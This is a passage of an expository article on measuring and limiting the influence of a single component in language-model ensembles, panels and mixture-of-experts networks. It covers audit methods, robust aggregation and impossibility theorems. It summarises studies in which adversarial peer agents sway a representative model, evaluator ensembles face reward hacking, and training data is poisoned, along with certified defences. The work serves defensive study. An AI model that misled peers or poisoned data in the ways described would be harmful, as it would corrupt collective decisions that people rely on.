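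Correlations between pairs can also hide what a larger group has in common. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and any two are wrong together on a quarter of them, as independent models would be. There are at least two ways this could happen:

- On every question, either exactly one model is wrong or all three are, with the four possible patterns equally common. All three then fail together on 25% of questions.
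- On every question, either none of the models is wrong or exactly two are, again with four equally common patterns. The three never fail together.

Every pair of models looks the same in both cases. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) uses this general fact to argue that designers should directly measure how often all the models get the same question wrong, because no vote or choice among their answers can then be right.

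Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. Estimates of this rate based on correlations between pairs of models were little more than 2%. The sample of joint failures is small, but a similar gap appeared on harder maths problems and in programming.

When Chen gave models 79 difficult science questions as multiple choice, at least one model got each question right. Without the options, every model was wrong on 10 of the 79. In a large pool, some model will often pick the right option by chance, which can hide that none of them could answer without the options.

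Diversity still helped when the models were about equally accurate. Three answers from different models beat three from the best model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. When Chen combined models of unequal quality, the vote usually did worse than its best member. Across 455 groups of three, the vote scored an average of 10 points below that member on hard questions and 2 points below on easier ones.

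Chen also asked GPT-5-mini to choose which of 15 models should answer each question, based on a summary of their strengths. It chose the same model every time, so one member determined all of the system's answers. This wasn't obviously a mistake, since that model had the highest overall accuracy and none of the more elaborate methods did clearly better.

Comparing the scores of a panel's members can't reveal an error they all share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this by substitution. If five judges all give an essay 8 out of 10, the essay may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 6 and all five may have overrated it by 2. Telling these cases apart requires information from outside the panel, which isn't available for an unsettled question.

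### Votes, discussions and final verdicts

The models in a panel may answer separately and then vote, or they may read each other's answers first. Discussion can correct mistakes, and several studies have found that it improves reasoning. But it can also make the votes less independent, so that nine matching votes may reflect the influence of one persuasive model.

In a third design, a final model reads the others' answers and writes the verdict. This model is privileged even if nobody has assigned any weights, because its output is the ensemble's output and it can overrule a unanimous panel. But a model whose arguments persuade it can have more influence than a single vote would provide.

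In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied such a "representative agent" with five peers. They varied the number of peers instructed to argue for the same wrong answer from zero to five, while the other peers tried to answer correctly. The questions covered academic subjects, social stereotypes and the choice of software tools.

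Most representatives withstood one or two misleading peers, but their accuracy collapsed with three. Gemma3 12B was right less than 10% of the time when all five peers were misleading. Replacing the representative with o4-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, didn't prevent the collapse.

This is roughly what a majority vote would do, since three matching wrong answers out of five would win. Unlike a count of separate votes, however, the representative could also be swayed by a longer argument, which made it less reliable. When a single misleading peer wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, accuracy fell on most tasks, by about 10 points in the worst cases that Ko and colleagues highlight. Misleading peers also had more influence when they were more capable models, and sometimes when they came from the same family as the representative.

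The instructions may explain some of this, because Ko and colleagues told the representative to choose an answer "based on the responses generated by other agents" and to combine their views into one conclusion. A representative that follows a majority is partly doing what it was asked to do. Most of the models are much weaker than current ones, so the exact accuracies probably don't apply to newer models.

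The stereotype questions come closest to testing what happens when the evidence doesn't settle an answer. In one version, a short text identified the right person. In the other, the text didn't contain enough information, so the correct answer was that nobody could tell. Without enough information, the representative usually resisted one or two misleading peers but gave way quickly to three. With a clear text, its accuracy began to fall with one misleading peer, but the decline was less steep. Evidence therefore gave some protection against a majority, but the 10-point drop from longer arguments occurred even though the text contained the answer.

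A panel can go wrong even without misleading peers if the evidence itself is misleading. In Hu, He and colleagues (2026), *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, the panel's members all tried to interpret the evidence correctly. The researchers built social media feeds from true statements about six news events, arranging the statements to suggest claims they didn't establish. For example, a feed might report that a police officer was present when an attack began and later that the officer had died. A reader could easily assume that the officer was the first victim, though the two reports don't show this.

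Five copies of a model read each feed separately and wrote reports before they learned which claim the researchers would ask about. Each copy then accepted or rejected the claim. The test covered 1,090 claims and 14 models, and 12 of the models accepted more than 65% of the claims overall.

| Who made the decision | Share of unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|
| Individual commercial models, on average | 74.4% |
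| Individual open-weight models, on average | 70.3% |
| Majority vote of the five copies | 59.6–75.0%, depending on the group of models |
| A judge that read the feed and all five reports | 57.7–69.5%, depending on the group of models |

If each copy had independently accepted 70% of the claims, a majority of the five would have accepted 84%. The actual majority votes stayed close to the individual rates, which suggests that the copies mostly accepted and rejected the same claims, and that using five copies of the same model added little to using one.

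The judge could have corrected this, because it had the original feed and could see where the reports went beyond it. It sometimes did, as when it rejected a claim about a suspect's religious conversion that four of the five copies had accepted. But it still accepted more than half of the claims for every group of models.

An accepted claim might have been true, since the researchers chose rumours that the supplied statements didn't establish. The error was to treat an open question as settled. The intelligence chief in the earlier example had good reason to overrule the officers, having seen all of their separate evidence. This judge also had all five reports, but they interpreted the same posts, so they gave it no new evidence about the claim.

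## How to detect a component with outsized influence

Suppose three models hold 51, 25 and 24 votes out of 100, and their panel gives the answer with more than half the votes. The model with 51 votes decides every question. If the votes change slightly to 49, 26 and 25, any two models can outvote the third, so all three have equal power even though one has almost twice the votes of either other model.

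The Banzhaf index measures this difference. A member's index is the share of all possible combinations of the other members' votes in which its own vote decides the outcome. With three members, the other two can vote in four ways.

| Panel | Member's votes | Combinations in which the member decides | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51, 25, 24 | 51 | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| | 25 | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| | 24 | 0 of 4 | 0 |
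| 49, 26, 25 | 49 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| | 26 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| | 25 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |

In the second panel, each model decides the outcome when the other two disagree. Some papers scale the index differently. For example, *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (Kakimura and Terai, 2025) divides by the number of combinations of all members' votes, which halves every value.

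*Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) traces the idea to the British geneticist Lionel Penrose, who published it in 1946, 19 years before John Banzhaf reinvented it. Penrose also found that the index equals 2r − 1, where r is the chance that the outcome matches the member's vote. In the panel of nine models, the bloc of four matched the outcome 97% of the time, so its index is 0.94 even though it has only 44% of the votes.

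The index assumes that the other members vote like independent, fair coin flips. If the models with 26 and 25 votes share a base model and always agree, they have 51 votes between them, and the model with 49 never decides the outcome. Its index would still be 0.5, because the calculation uses only the number of votes each model has.

### Influence on a single question

The Banzhaf index averages a component's influence over all the ways the other components might vote. We can measure its influence on a particular question by replacing its answer, holding the other components' answers fixed, and seeing how much the ensemble's answer changes.

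In a linear pool, a component's greatest possible influence equals its weight. In the first example, moving the privileged component's answer from 0 to 1 moves the pool from 0.02 to 0.82, a change of 0.8. In a majority vote, a member's influence on a question is either 0 or 1. Averaging that influence over all combinations of the others' votes gives the member's Banzhaf index.

A component can have a large influence without dictating the answer. If an ensemble outputs "yes" only when all three of its models do, one model can turn a unanimous "yes" into a "no", but so can either of the others. Testing for dictation therefore involves changing all the other components instead of the one being tested.

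No simple formula gives a component's greatest possible influence in a network, so researchers have to measure it. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested whether routing statistics could be a shortcut in three mixture-of-experts models. They ranked the experts active on a token by a statistic, such as how often the router uses them, then removed the top-ranked expert, restored it, and removed the bottom-ranked one. If the statistic were a good guide, removing the top-ranked expert would do more damage.

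They tried this for 60 combinations of statistic and layer, with 200 tokens each, and found no reliable difference in any. Even the router's weight for that token reliably predicted influence in only one of 15 tests, at the last layer of OLMoE. A high expert contribution index, which is an average of routing weights, is therefore weak evidence of influence.

Many experts in mixture-of-experts models such as OLMoE are redundant. When Engmann and colleagues removed seven of OLMoE's eight active experts at one of the early or middle layers they tested, the probability of the correct next token fell by only about 8% on average. The same removal at the last layer reduced it by about 35%.

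Other researchers have had more success with routing statistics. *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026) found that frequency of use and average routing score both helped choose which experts to delete to shrink a model, while *KEEP* (2026) cites two earlier papers as showing that such statistics are bad indicators by themselves. These results may be compatible, because a statistic can be useful on average over a whole model and still fail to predict how an expert affects one answer, which is what an audit of a particular question needs to know.

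### What the available tests measure

| Test | Cost | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation: remove the component | One run per component and question | The ensemble may break, or other components may compensate |
| Replacement: insert a different answer or output | One run per component and replacement | The result depends on what the tester inserts |
| Small perturbation: change the output slightly | One calculation can cover every component | Thresholds and vetoes don't show up |
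| Shapley value: average the effect of adding the component to every possible group | The number of groups doubles with each extra component | Identical components split the credit |
| Retraining without the component | At least one training run per component | The remaining components change too |

Ablation shows whether an ensemble can work without a component. It is a poor way to find which component determines an answer's content, because a component such as a Super Expert can be essential without biasing the ensemble towards any particular answer.

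Ablating a component in a network also means replacing its output, usually with zeros, its average output or its output on some other text. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead searches for the constant that does the least damage, and finds that this constant often does much less damage than zeros or the average. Some of the damage in an ordinary ablation therefore comes from the replacement.

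*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) explains how setting a neuron to zero can add a signal instead of removing one. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 6 when a statement is true and 4 when it is false, so the neutral value is 5. Setting the neuron to zero moves it five times as far below neutral as a false statement would, which adds a strong "false" signal.

Replacing a component's output, which researchers call activation patching when the component is inside a network, gives more control than ablation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves one component's output, and substitutes it for the same component's output on the Colosseum prompt. If "Paris" becomes more likely, the component carries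 information about the landmark. Patching a component that only handles English grammar makes no difference, because both prompts are in English, whereas ablation would detect that component too.

Replacement therefore comes closer to showing which component sets the content, but the result can depend on the direction of the replacement. Suppose either of two components is enough to produce the right answer. Putting a wrong output into one changes nothing, because the other still works, but if both were wrong, putting a right output into one restores the answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) also found that varying the prompts and the measure of success could lead to quite different conclusions.

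Small perturbations take much less computation, because a single gradient calculation can estimate the effect of a slight change in every component. The estimate is exact for a linear pool, but it fails for the logarithmic pool in the first example, where a small component has 2% of the weight and gives a probability of 0.1. Based on the gradient, lowering that probability to 0 should reduce the pool by about 0.004. The pool actually falls from 0.79 to 0, because a zero from any component acts as a veto. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a sensible compromise, in which the fast estimates are used to make a shortlist that is then checked with exact replacement.

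A component's Shapley value is its average contribution when the components join the ensemble one at a time in a random order. In a vote, this is the probability that the component's arrival decides the outcome, according to *The Shapley Value of Classifiers in Ensemble Games* (2021). The values are 1, 0 and 0 for the panel with 51, 25 and 24 votes, and one-third each for the panel with 49, 26 and 25.

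*Beyond forecast leaderboards* (2024) uses Shapley values to measure how much each model contributes to the accuracy of an ensemble forecast. Measuring accuracy requires a known outcome, so on an unsettled question we could only calculate how much each component contributes to the ensemble's answer. An exact calculation also requires evaluating every possible group of components, which means 1,024 groups for 10 components and over a billion for 30. *SHAPE* (2026), a method for pruning experts, instead estimates each expert's contribution from the groups that the router chose.

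A more basic problem is that Shapley values divide a fixed total among the components. Felsenthal and Machover argue that this makes sense for sharing a prize but not for measuring influence. If three voters switch from majority rule to requiring unanimity, their Shapley values stay at one-third each, while their Banzhaf indices fall from 0.5 to 0.25. Shapley values can't show that each voter now decides the outcome less often, because they always add up to one.

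Retraining without a component shows whether the ensemble could have worked without it. This is useful to a designer but doesn't show what the component does in the existing ensemble. Retraining is particularly unreliable on unsettled questions, because a new random seed alone can change the answers. We would need several training runs with the component and several without it to separate the component's effect from the seed's.

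### An audit for unsettled questions

Measuring influence doesn't require a correct answer. An auditor can therefore check whether a component counts for more on questions that no evidence settles than on questions with known answers:

1. Choose components with equal records on settled questions, so that their past accuracy gives no reason to favour one of them.
2. Find unsettled questions on which these components disagree, and settled questions on which they disagree by a similar amount.
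3. On each question, replace one component's answer with an opposing one, hold the rest fixed, and note the change in the ensemble's answer. Do this for every component in turn.
4. Hold the suspected component fixed and replace all the others together.
5. Compare the results for the two kinds of question.

Disagreement matters because a unanimous vote can hide a component's influence. If the models with 49, 26 and 25 votes all output "yes", replacing any one answer does not change the result, so all three seem to have no influence.

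In this example with invented numbers, models A, B and C each send a probability and a short argument to a judge, another model that also reads the available evidence and gives the final probability. Each of the three is right on about 80% of settled questions. The auditor takes 100 questions of each kind, changes one model's probability from 0.9 to 0.1 or the reverse, and replaces its argument with an equally long one for the other side, since length alone can sway a judge.

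| Answer replaced | Average change in the judge's probability, settled questions | Average change, unsettled questions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| B and C together | 0.30 | 0.12 |

The three models have about the same influence on settled questions, but A has ten times as much influence as B on unsettled ones. If the changes vary from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2, each average has a standard error of 0.02, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

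When the judge had less evidence of its own, A gained influence, but B and C lost more than half of theirs. If the judge were simply relying more on the models, B and C should have gained influence too. It seems to give A more weight for some other reason, perhaps because A and the judge belong to the same model family. A still doesn't determine the answer alone, since replacing B and C together moves it by 0.12.

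The audit would take five runs of the judge per question, or 1,000 in total. If the ensemble used a fixed formula instead of a judge, the auditor would only need to recalculate the result. In a network, the auditor could get the opposing output by rewording the question so that the component favours the other answer, then measure the change with the belief push from the sycophancy experiments.

### When components interact

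Replacing one component at a time can miss effects that depend on two components together. To find an interaction between A and B, an auditor has to compare

(effect of replacing B after replacing A) − (effect of replacing B with A unchanged).

If the difference is zero, B's measured influence stays the same when A changes. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows how much single replacements can leave undetermined. Suppose an ensemble's answer depends on five components through a formula with terms up to the third power, which has 56 coefficients. If the components affect one another only linearly, replacing them one at a time gives at most 16 independent constraints on those coefficients, however often the auditor repeats it.

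An interaction that single tests could miss may still be small. Kadu and colleagues made the full comparison for two types of attention head in GPT-2 small, an early language model. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.6% of its typical size.

Larger groups of heads in the same model can interact strongly. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, studied sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads as the circuit for this task. The effect of the other 118 heads depended on whether the circuit was intact. Replacing their outputs alone lowered the score of the right name, relative to the wrong one, by 1.44, but replacing them after the circuit's outputs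 had been replaced raised it by 1.08.

Interactions tend to be smaller when the replacement is close to the original. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked heads twice, once by putting altered outputs into the original run and once by putting original outputs into the altered run. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. With less similar prompts, the correlation fell to about 0.51 in GPT-2 small and as low as 0.10 in a larger version. Auditors should therefore change as little as possible besides the answer itself.

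An auditor could also replace components in pairs, which is feasible for a panel of models but not for a large network. Ten models form 45 pairs, while the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B form almost 19 million. If the auditor already knows that some models share a base model or usually make the same errors, it makes sense to replace those models' answers together.

### Components that compensate

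An important component can look unimportant in an ablation because other components compensate for its absence. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this in *The Hydra Effect* when they ablated attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model. For layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers offset about 70% of the drop in the favoured next token's score.

We can't correct for this by assuming that 70% is always missing. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads in several models on ordinary text. The compensation was usually incomplete, varied greatly from one token to the next, and was sometimes larger than the original loss.

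*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, where three heads copy the right name to the output when the model completes a sentence. Ablating all three changes the right name's lead over the wrong one, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

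One way to find backup heads is to ablate each remaining head twice, once with the three main heads present and once without them, and look for heads whose effect grows when the main heads are gone. This method ranked a backup above an ordinary head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. It takes only two runs per candidate, but the researcher has to know which main heads to remove.

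Ahmad and colleagues doubt that backups switch on. In four language models judging whether statements were true, they gradually weakened the one or two neurons that contributed most to the verdict. Of the 81 later parts they examined, 52 opposed the verdict less as the main signal weakened. The change was roughly proportional, which suggests that the opposition was already there and the ablation only reduced it.

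Some networks seem to lack backups. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit for distinguishing living from non-living things in four models and searched for another that could do the same. It found no compact replacement, although many components could still each be compensating a little.

Suppose component A sets the ensemble's answer to an unsettled question, and component B would give the same answer if A were missing. Removing A changes nothing, so A seems to have no influence. Giving A the opposite answer would reveal its influence, as long as B responds only to A's absence. But counterweights also respond to changes in a component's content, so replacing that content can still understate how much the component matters.

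### Knowing that a question is unsettled

The audit also assumes that someone can tell which questions are unsettled. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a sentence is independent of the axioms, and statisticians can often show that their data don't identify a parameter. Nobody can do the equivalent for a large language model, because that would mean checking everything in its training data for evidence about the question.

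In the invented example, A's training data might have included the answers to some of the supposedly unsettled questions. Its arguments might then contain facts that B and C lacked, and the judge would be right to give those arguments more weight. Equal records on the settled questions don't rule this out, because A could have more information about these particular subjects.

One solution is to build the uncertainty into training, as in the experiment where small language models learned from sentences that fitted two grammatical rules. The researchers chose the sentences, so they could be confident that the data didn't favour either rule. This is practical for small models but would be very expensive for large ones.

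For existing models, auditors could use questions about future events. No model can have read the outcomes, although some may have better evidence than others. Once the outcomes are known, auditors can check whether A was right more often than B and C on the questions where it had extra influence. If it was, the judge may have had good reason to favour it there. Auditors can't make this check on questions that never resolve.

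## Limiting the influence of one component

The simplest way to limit a component's influence is to cap its weight. If every weight in a linear pool is at most c, no component can move the pool's answer by more than c. In the first example, a cap of 0.3 would reduce the privileged component's weight from 0.8 to 0.3, leave 0.7 for the other nine components combined, and lower the pool's answer from 0.74 to 0.34.

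The bound doesn't apply to a logarithmic pool, where even a component with a small weight can veto an outcome. It also doesn't limit the combined influence of copies of one model that act as a bloc, so the designer has to know which components belong together.

A cap also reduces accuracy on questions that do get answered. Suppose one component of a Bayesian mixture gives a probability of 0.9 to everything that happens and the others give 0.5. If no component's weight can exceed 0.5, the mixture gives each outcome a probability of at most 0.7, so each outcome adds at least ln(0.9/0.7) ≈ 0.25 to the mixture's excess loss over the best component. After 100 outcomes the excess is at least 25, and it keeps growing. If the best component started with a weight of 0.1 and there were no cap, the excess would never exceed ln(10) ≈ 2.3.

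A designer might therefore want to cap weights only on unsettled questions. The designer would then have to know which questions are unsettled, and using different weights for different questions can produce numbers that aren't probabilities.

### Medians and trimmed means

Another approach is to ignore extreme answers. The median is the middle answer, or the average of the two middle ones if the number of components is even. A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of answers from each end and averages the rest.

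Suppose nine components give 0.06, 0.07 and so on up to 0.14, and a tenth can give anything from 0 to 1. As the tenth answer goes from 0 to 1, the ordinary mean rises from 0.09 to 0.19. The median and a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest answers both rise only from 0.095 to 0.105.

The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest share of components that could push its result arbitrarily far by changing their answers. For ten components, it is 1/10 for the mean, 2/10 for a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest answers, and 5/10 for the median. The definition applies directly to unbounded scores, such as those of reward models. Probabilities can't go beyond 0 and 1, but if ten components all start at 0.1 and some switch to 1, each rule's result first moves when the same share of components has switched.

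| Components that switch to 1 | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

The median must be unweighted to limit the influence of one component. A weighted median is the answer with no more than half the total weight on either side. A component with 0.8 of the weight would always supply that answer and so dictate the result, which it can't do in a linear pool.

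Even an unweighted median can give one component a lot of influence when the others disagree strongly. If four components answer 0.1 and four answer 0.9, a ninth can put the median anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. It could move an equally weighted mean by at most 0.11. Such splits could easily occur on unsettled questions, since the small language models trained on ambiguous grammar examples tended to follow one rule or the other almost completely.

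### Influence that a component has to earn

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) proposed a rule that, unlike caps and medians, takes account of how good a component has been. The paper deals with websites that use people's ratings to recommend things to a target user. Sellers may create many fake accounts to promote their products, and a side market already sold high ratings on the news site Digg.

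Their "influence limiter" records how much each rating changes the prediction for the target user. If the target user later rates the item, the system can calculate whether that change made the prediction better or worse. On the next item, the rater's influence is small enough that

largest possible damage ≤ total improvement so far + c/n.

The designer wants to withstand n fake accounts and limit their total net damage to c. Each account can do at most c/n more harm than good, so n accounts can do at most c in net damage.

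For example, suppose predictions range from 0 to 1, with c = 1 and n = 100. A new rater can move the first prediction by up to 0.01. If the rater moves it by that much in the right direction, the allowance doubles to 0.02, and it can double again with each further success. After seven successes the allowance is 1.28, enough to move a prediction across the whole scale. A rater who uses the full allowance and is wrong loses all of it.

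The drawback is that the system mostly ignores good raters at first. Protection against 10,000 fake accounts would require a starting allowance of 0.0001, so a rater would need 14 successes instead of seven. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(n/c), and that in the worst case no rule with the same protection can do much better. Telling an informed rater from a lucky guesser takes many ratings. Therefore, no useful system can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts.

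*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Paul Christiano, 2016) has a similar aim for users deciding whether to deal with one another. Its protocol limits the damage each malicious or incompetent user can do, and this guarantee holds simultaneously for groups with incompatible tastes.

The influence limiter does not protect predictions on unsettled questions, because a rater gains or loses influence only on items that the target user later rates. Someone with an allowance of 1.28 could distort the predictions for a thousand items the target user never rates and still have 1.28. They could plan this by rating honestly the items they expect the target user to rate, and dishonestly the others. Their good record on the first group would be no evidence about their ratings of the second.

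A designer could deduct from a rater's allowance for every change on an unrated item, as if the change were wrong. This would limit how many unsettled questions a rater could influence, but a rater with a large allowance could still use it all on one. The budgeter in a logical inductor has the same weakness, because a trader with a large enough finite budget can set the limiting price of an independent sentence.

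### Voting among models trained on separate data

A designer who trains the components can also control which data each one learns from. In deep partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, the designer divides the training data into parts that don't overlap, trains one model on each part and takes a vote. A corrupted training example can then affect only one model.

In the worst case, a corrupted example moves one model's vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. A lead of at least 2k + 1 votes therefore guarantees that k corrupted examples can't change the result. If nine models vote 6–3, for instance, one changed vote leaves the result at 5–4, but a second would make it 4–5. This holds whatever causes a vote to change, so a lead of three or more also shows that no single member decided the answer.

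Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended this method to language models in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. In one experiment, they divided 50,000 examples of choosing software tools into 500 parts and trained a copy of a small language model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 examples to make the ensemble choose a particular wrong tool. This is almost the highest figure possible with 500 votes, so nearly all the models must have agreed in that case.

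The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model without this training. Running the 500 models one after another took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3, although enough hardware could run them all at once. A version that retrained only the last three layers was about six times faster, but its accuracy was 54% and its median guarantee was 163 examples.

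The guarantee covers only the 50,000 examples, not the pretrained model from which all 500 models started. A fault in that pretrained model could therefore affect every vote and produce a unanimous wrong answer.

Longer texts are also harder to guarantee, because a change to one token alters the input for every later one. With 20 models trained on people's preferences between responses, the first token was guaranteed safe from one corrupted example for 86–95% of prompts, depending on the language model, but from nine for only 10–46%. The guaranteed part of a response averaged about six tokens with one corrupted example and less than one token with nine.

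The ensembles did much better against an actual attack than guaranteed. Ghitu and Wicker corrupted 10% of the preference data, far more than the guarantees cover. The attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model and at most 6% of the time against an ensemble.

The basic guarantee is conservative because it assumes that one bad example can change a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many wrong labels it would take to change each model's vote, then find the fewest that would change enough votes to alter the ensemble's prediction. In the 6–3 example, an attacker has to change two votes. If changing each vote takes 20 wrong labels, the ensemble can withstand 39 wrong labels instead of one.

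By this calculation, a designer should sometimes use fewer parts. On a standard set of small photographs, ten models could withstand 219 wrong labels in the median case, while 1,000 models trained on smaller parts could withstand 173. On handwritten digits, 12 models could withstand 356 and 1,200 models could withstand 82. These results come from training methods that strongly discourage a model from relying on individual labels. When training discouraged this very little, using more parts helped. The calculations are exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, which ordinary networks approximate.

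In several tests, one model trained on all the data had stronger guarantees against wrong labels than an ensemble of models trained on parts of it. But the single model determines every answer, so if its design makes it favour one answer to an unsettled question, no other model can outvote it.

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to networks of linked items by placing each link or label in exactly one part.

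### Noise that hides a single vote

An ensemble can also add random noise to its vote counts, so that one vote only slightly changes the chance of each result. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016) introduced this method, called PATE, to protect privacy. "Teacher" models trained on separate data vote on the answer, and a "student" model learns from the noisy results.

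*Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025) describes the usual version of noisy voting, which adds Laplace noise to each answer's vote count. If the noise has scale b, one teacher who changes its vote can multiply or divide the probability of any answer by at most e^(2/b). The 2 appears because changing a vote lowers one count and raises another. With b = 20, the factor is about 1.11, so one teacher could raise an answer's probability from 0.50 to at most about 0.55.

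This works only with many teachers. Suppose 80% of them choose one answer and the rest choose another, with the same noise in both cases.

| Teachers | Vote | Chance that noise reverses the result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8–2 | 43% |
| 250 | 200–50 | 0.1% |

The protection also weakens as the ensemble answers more questions. Multiplying the factors gives a simple bound, but after 100 questions it is about 22,000, which is too large to be useful. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) therefore limits the teachers to a fixed number of questions and trains the student on their answers.

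Recent work mostly aims for the same protection with less damage to the answers. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) found that Gaussian noise is close to the best choice for preserving the true winner. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) adds noise to text generation and adjusts the amount to how much the ensemble disagrees. A variant described in the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) answers only when the teachers largely agree.

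When the teachers split almost evenly on an unsettled question, noise usually decides the answer. This prevents any one teacher from dictating the answer, but gives no reason to think it is right.

### Requirements that only a dictatorship can meet

Several theorems show that no pooling rule can limit every component's influence and also satisfy some quite natural lists of other requirements.

One drawback of the median is that the resulting probabilities may not add up to 1. Suppose a ball is red, blue or green, and three components give these colours the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6). The median for each colour is 0.3, so the medians add up to 0.9.

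Wagner (2014), in *Arithmetic Probability Pooling*, gives a theorem that explains why this is hard to avoid. It assumes at least three mutually exclusive possibilities and a rule that produces valid probabilities for every combination of the components' beliefs. It then adds two requirements:

- The pooled probability of each possibility depends only on the probabilities that the components give to that possibility.
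- If every component gives a possibility zero, the pool does too.

Only linear pools that use the same weights for every possibility satisfy both conditions. The theorem allows one component to have all the weight but does not require it.

Under other conditions, the only possible rule is that extreme case, which always adopts one particular component's beliefs. *Arithmetic Probability Pooling* covers the case where the rule may use only a finite set of probabilities, such as multiples of 0.1. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) covers beliefs about continuous quantities, such as temperature. In the table, "event by event" means the pooled probability of an event depends only on the components' probabilities for that event.

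| What the rule combines | Requirements | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities from a finite set, for three or more possibilities | Wagner's two requirements | Dictatorship |
| Probability densities | Event by event; if all components treat two events as independent, the pool does too | Dictatorship |
| Densities that are positive everywhere | Event by event; updating everyone on shared evidence and then pooling gives the same result as pooling and then updating | Dictatorship |

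The first result is easy to see once we know the rule has to be a linear pool. If one component gives a possibility 0.1 and all the others give it 0, the pooled probability is 0.1 times that component's weight. This is a multiple of 0.1 only if the weight is 0 or 1. Wagner's theorem requires the finite set to contain 0, 1 − x for every member x, and the sum of any two members that add up to at most 1.

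For the second result, suppose two components have equal weights in a linear pool. One thinks that each of two coins has a 0.9 chance of landing heads, and the other thinks that each has a 0.1 chance. Both treat the coins as independent. The pool gives each coin a 0.5 chance of heads, but gives two heads a probability of

0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41,

not 0.25. The pool treats the coins as linked although neither component does. Only a weight of 1 removes this problem in every case.

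The third result follows from the case of the two racegoers. Updating a linear pool on shared evidence changes its weights, so the updated pool differs from what you get by pooling the updated beliefs with the old weights.

Requiring a pooling rule to treat all components alike can make things worse. Koliander and colleagues consider rules that work event by event and stay consistent when each component updates on its own evidence. Pooling the updated beliefs must match updating the original pool on some combination of the evidence, and that combination can't depend on anyone's beliefs. For densities that are positive everywhere, such a rule either lets one component dictate or gives the same fixed answer whatever the components believe. If the rule must also treat all components alike, only the fixed answer remains, and the designer chooses it.

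Similar theorems apply to votes. Suppose each component picks one of three or more answers. The rule must pick exactly one answer, at least one component must have picked it, and whether the rule picks an answer may depend only on which components picked that answer. By Wagner's theorem for finite sets of probabilities, the only possible rule is then dictatorship. An ordinary vote avoids this because whether an answer wins also depends on how the other votes are split. For example, an answer with two of five votes wins if the other three votes go to three different answers, but loses if they all go to the same one.

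Dietrich and List show that treating each proposition separately and respecting unanimous views leads to linear pooling for probabilities, but to dictatorship for yes-or-no judgements on suitably connected propositions.

*Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) extends the result to judgements about what is possible or necessary. The extension requires enough logical connections between the propositions, a rule that respects unanimity, and equal treatment of all propositions and their denials. The proof uses groups of components that always determine the outcome when their members agree. If two groups have this power, so does their overlap. For example, if components 1 and 2 form one such group and components 2 and 3 form another, then component 2 can dictate alone.

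A component can have an incentive to exaggerate its beliefs. In an equally weighted linear pool of two components, if one believes an event has probability 0.6 and the other reports 0.4, the first can move the result from 0.5 to 0.6 by reporting 0.8. *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021) shows that any rule that works event by event and removes this kind of incentive for beliefs about a numerical quantity must let one component dictate the result.

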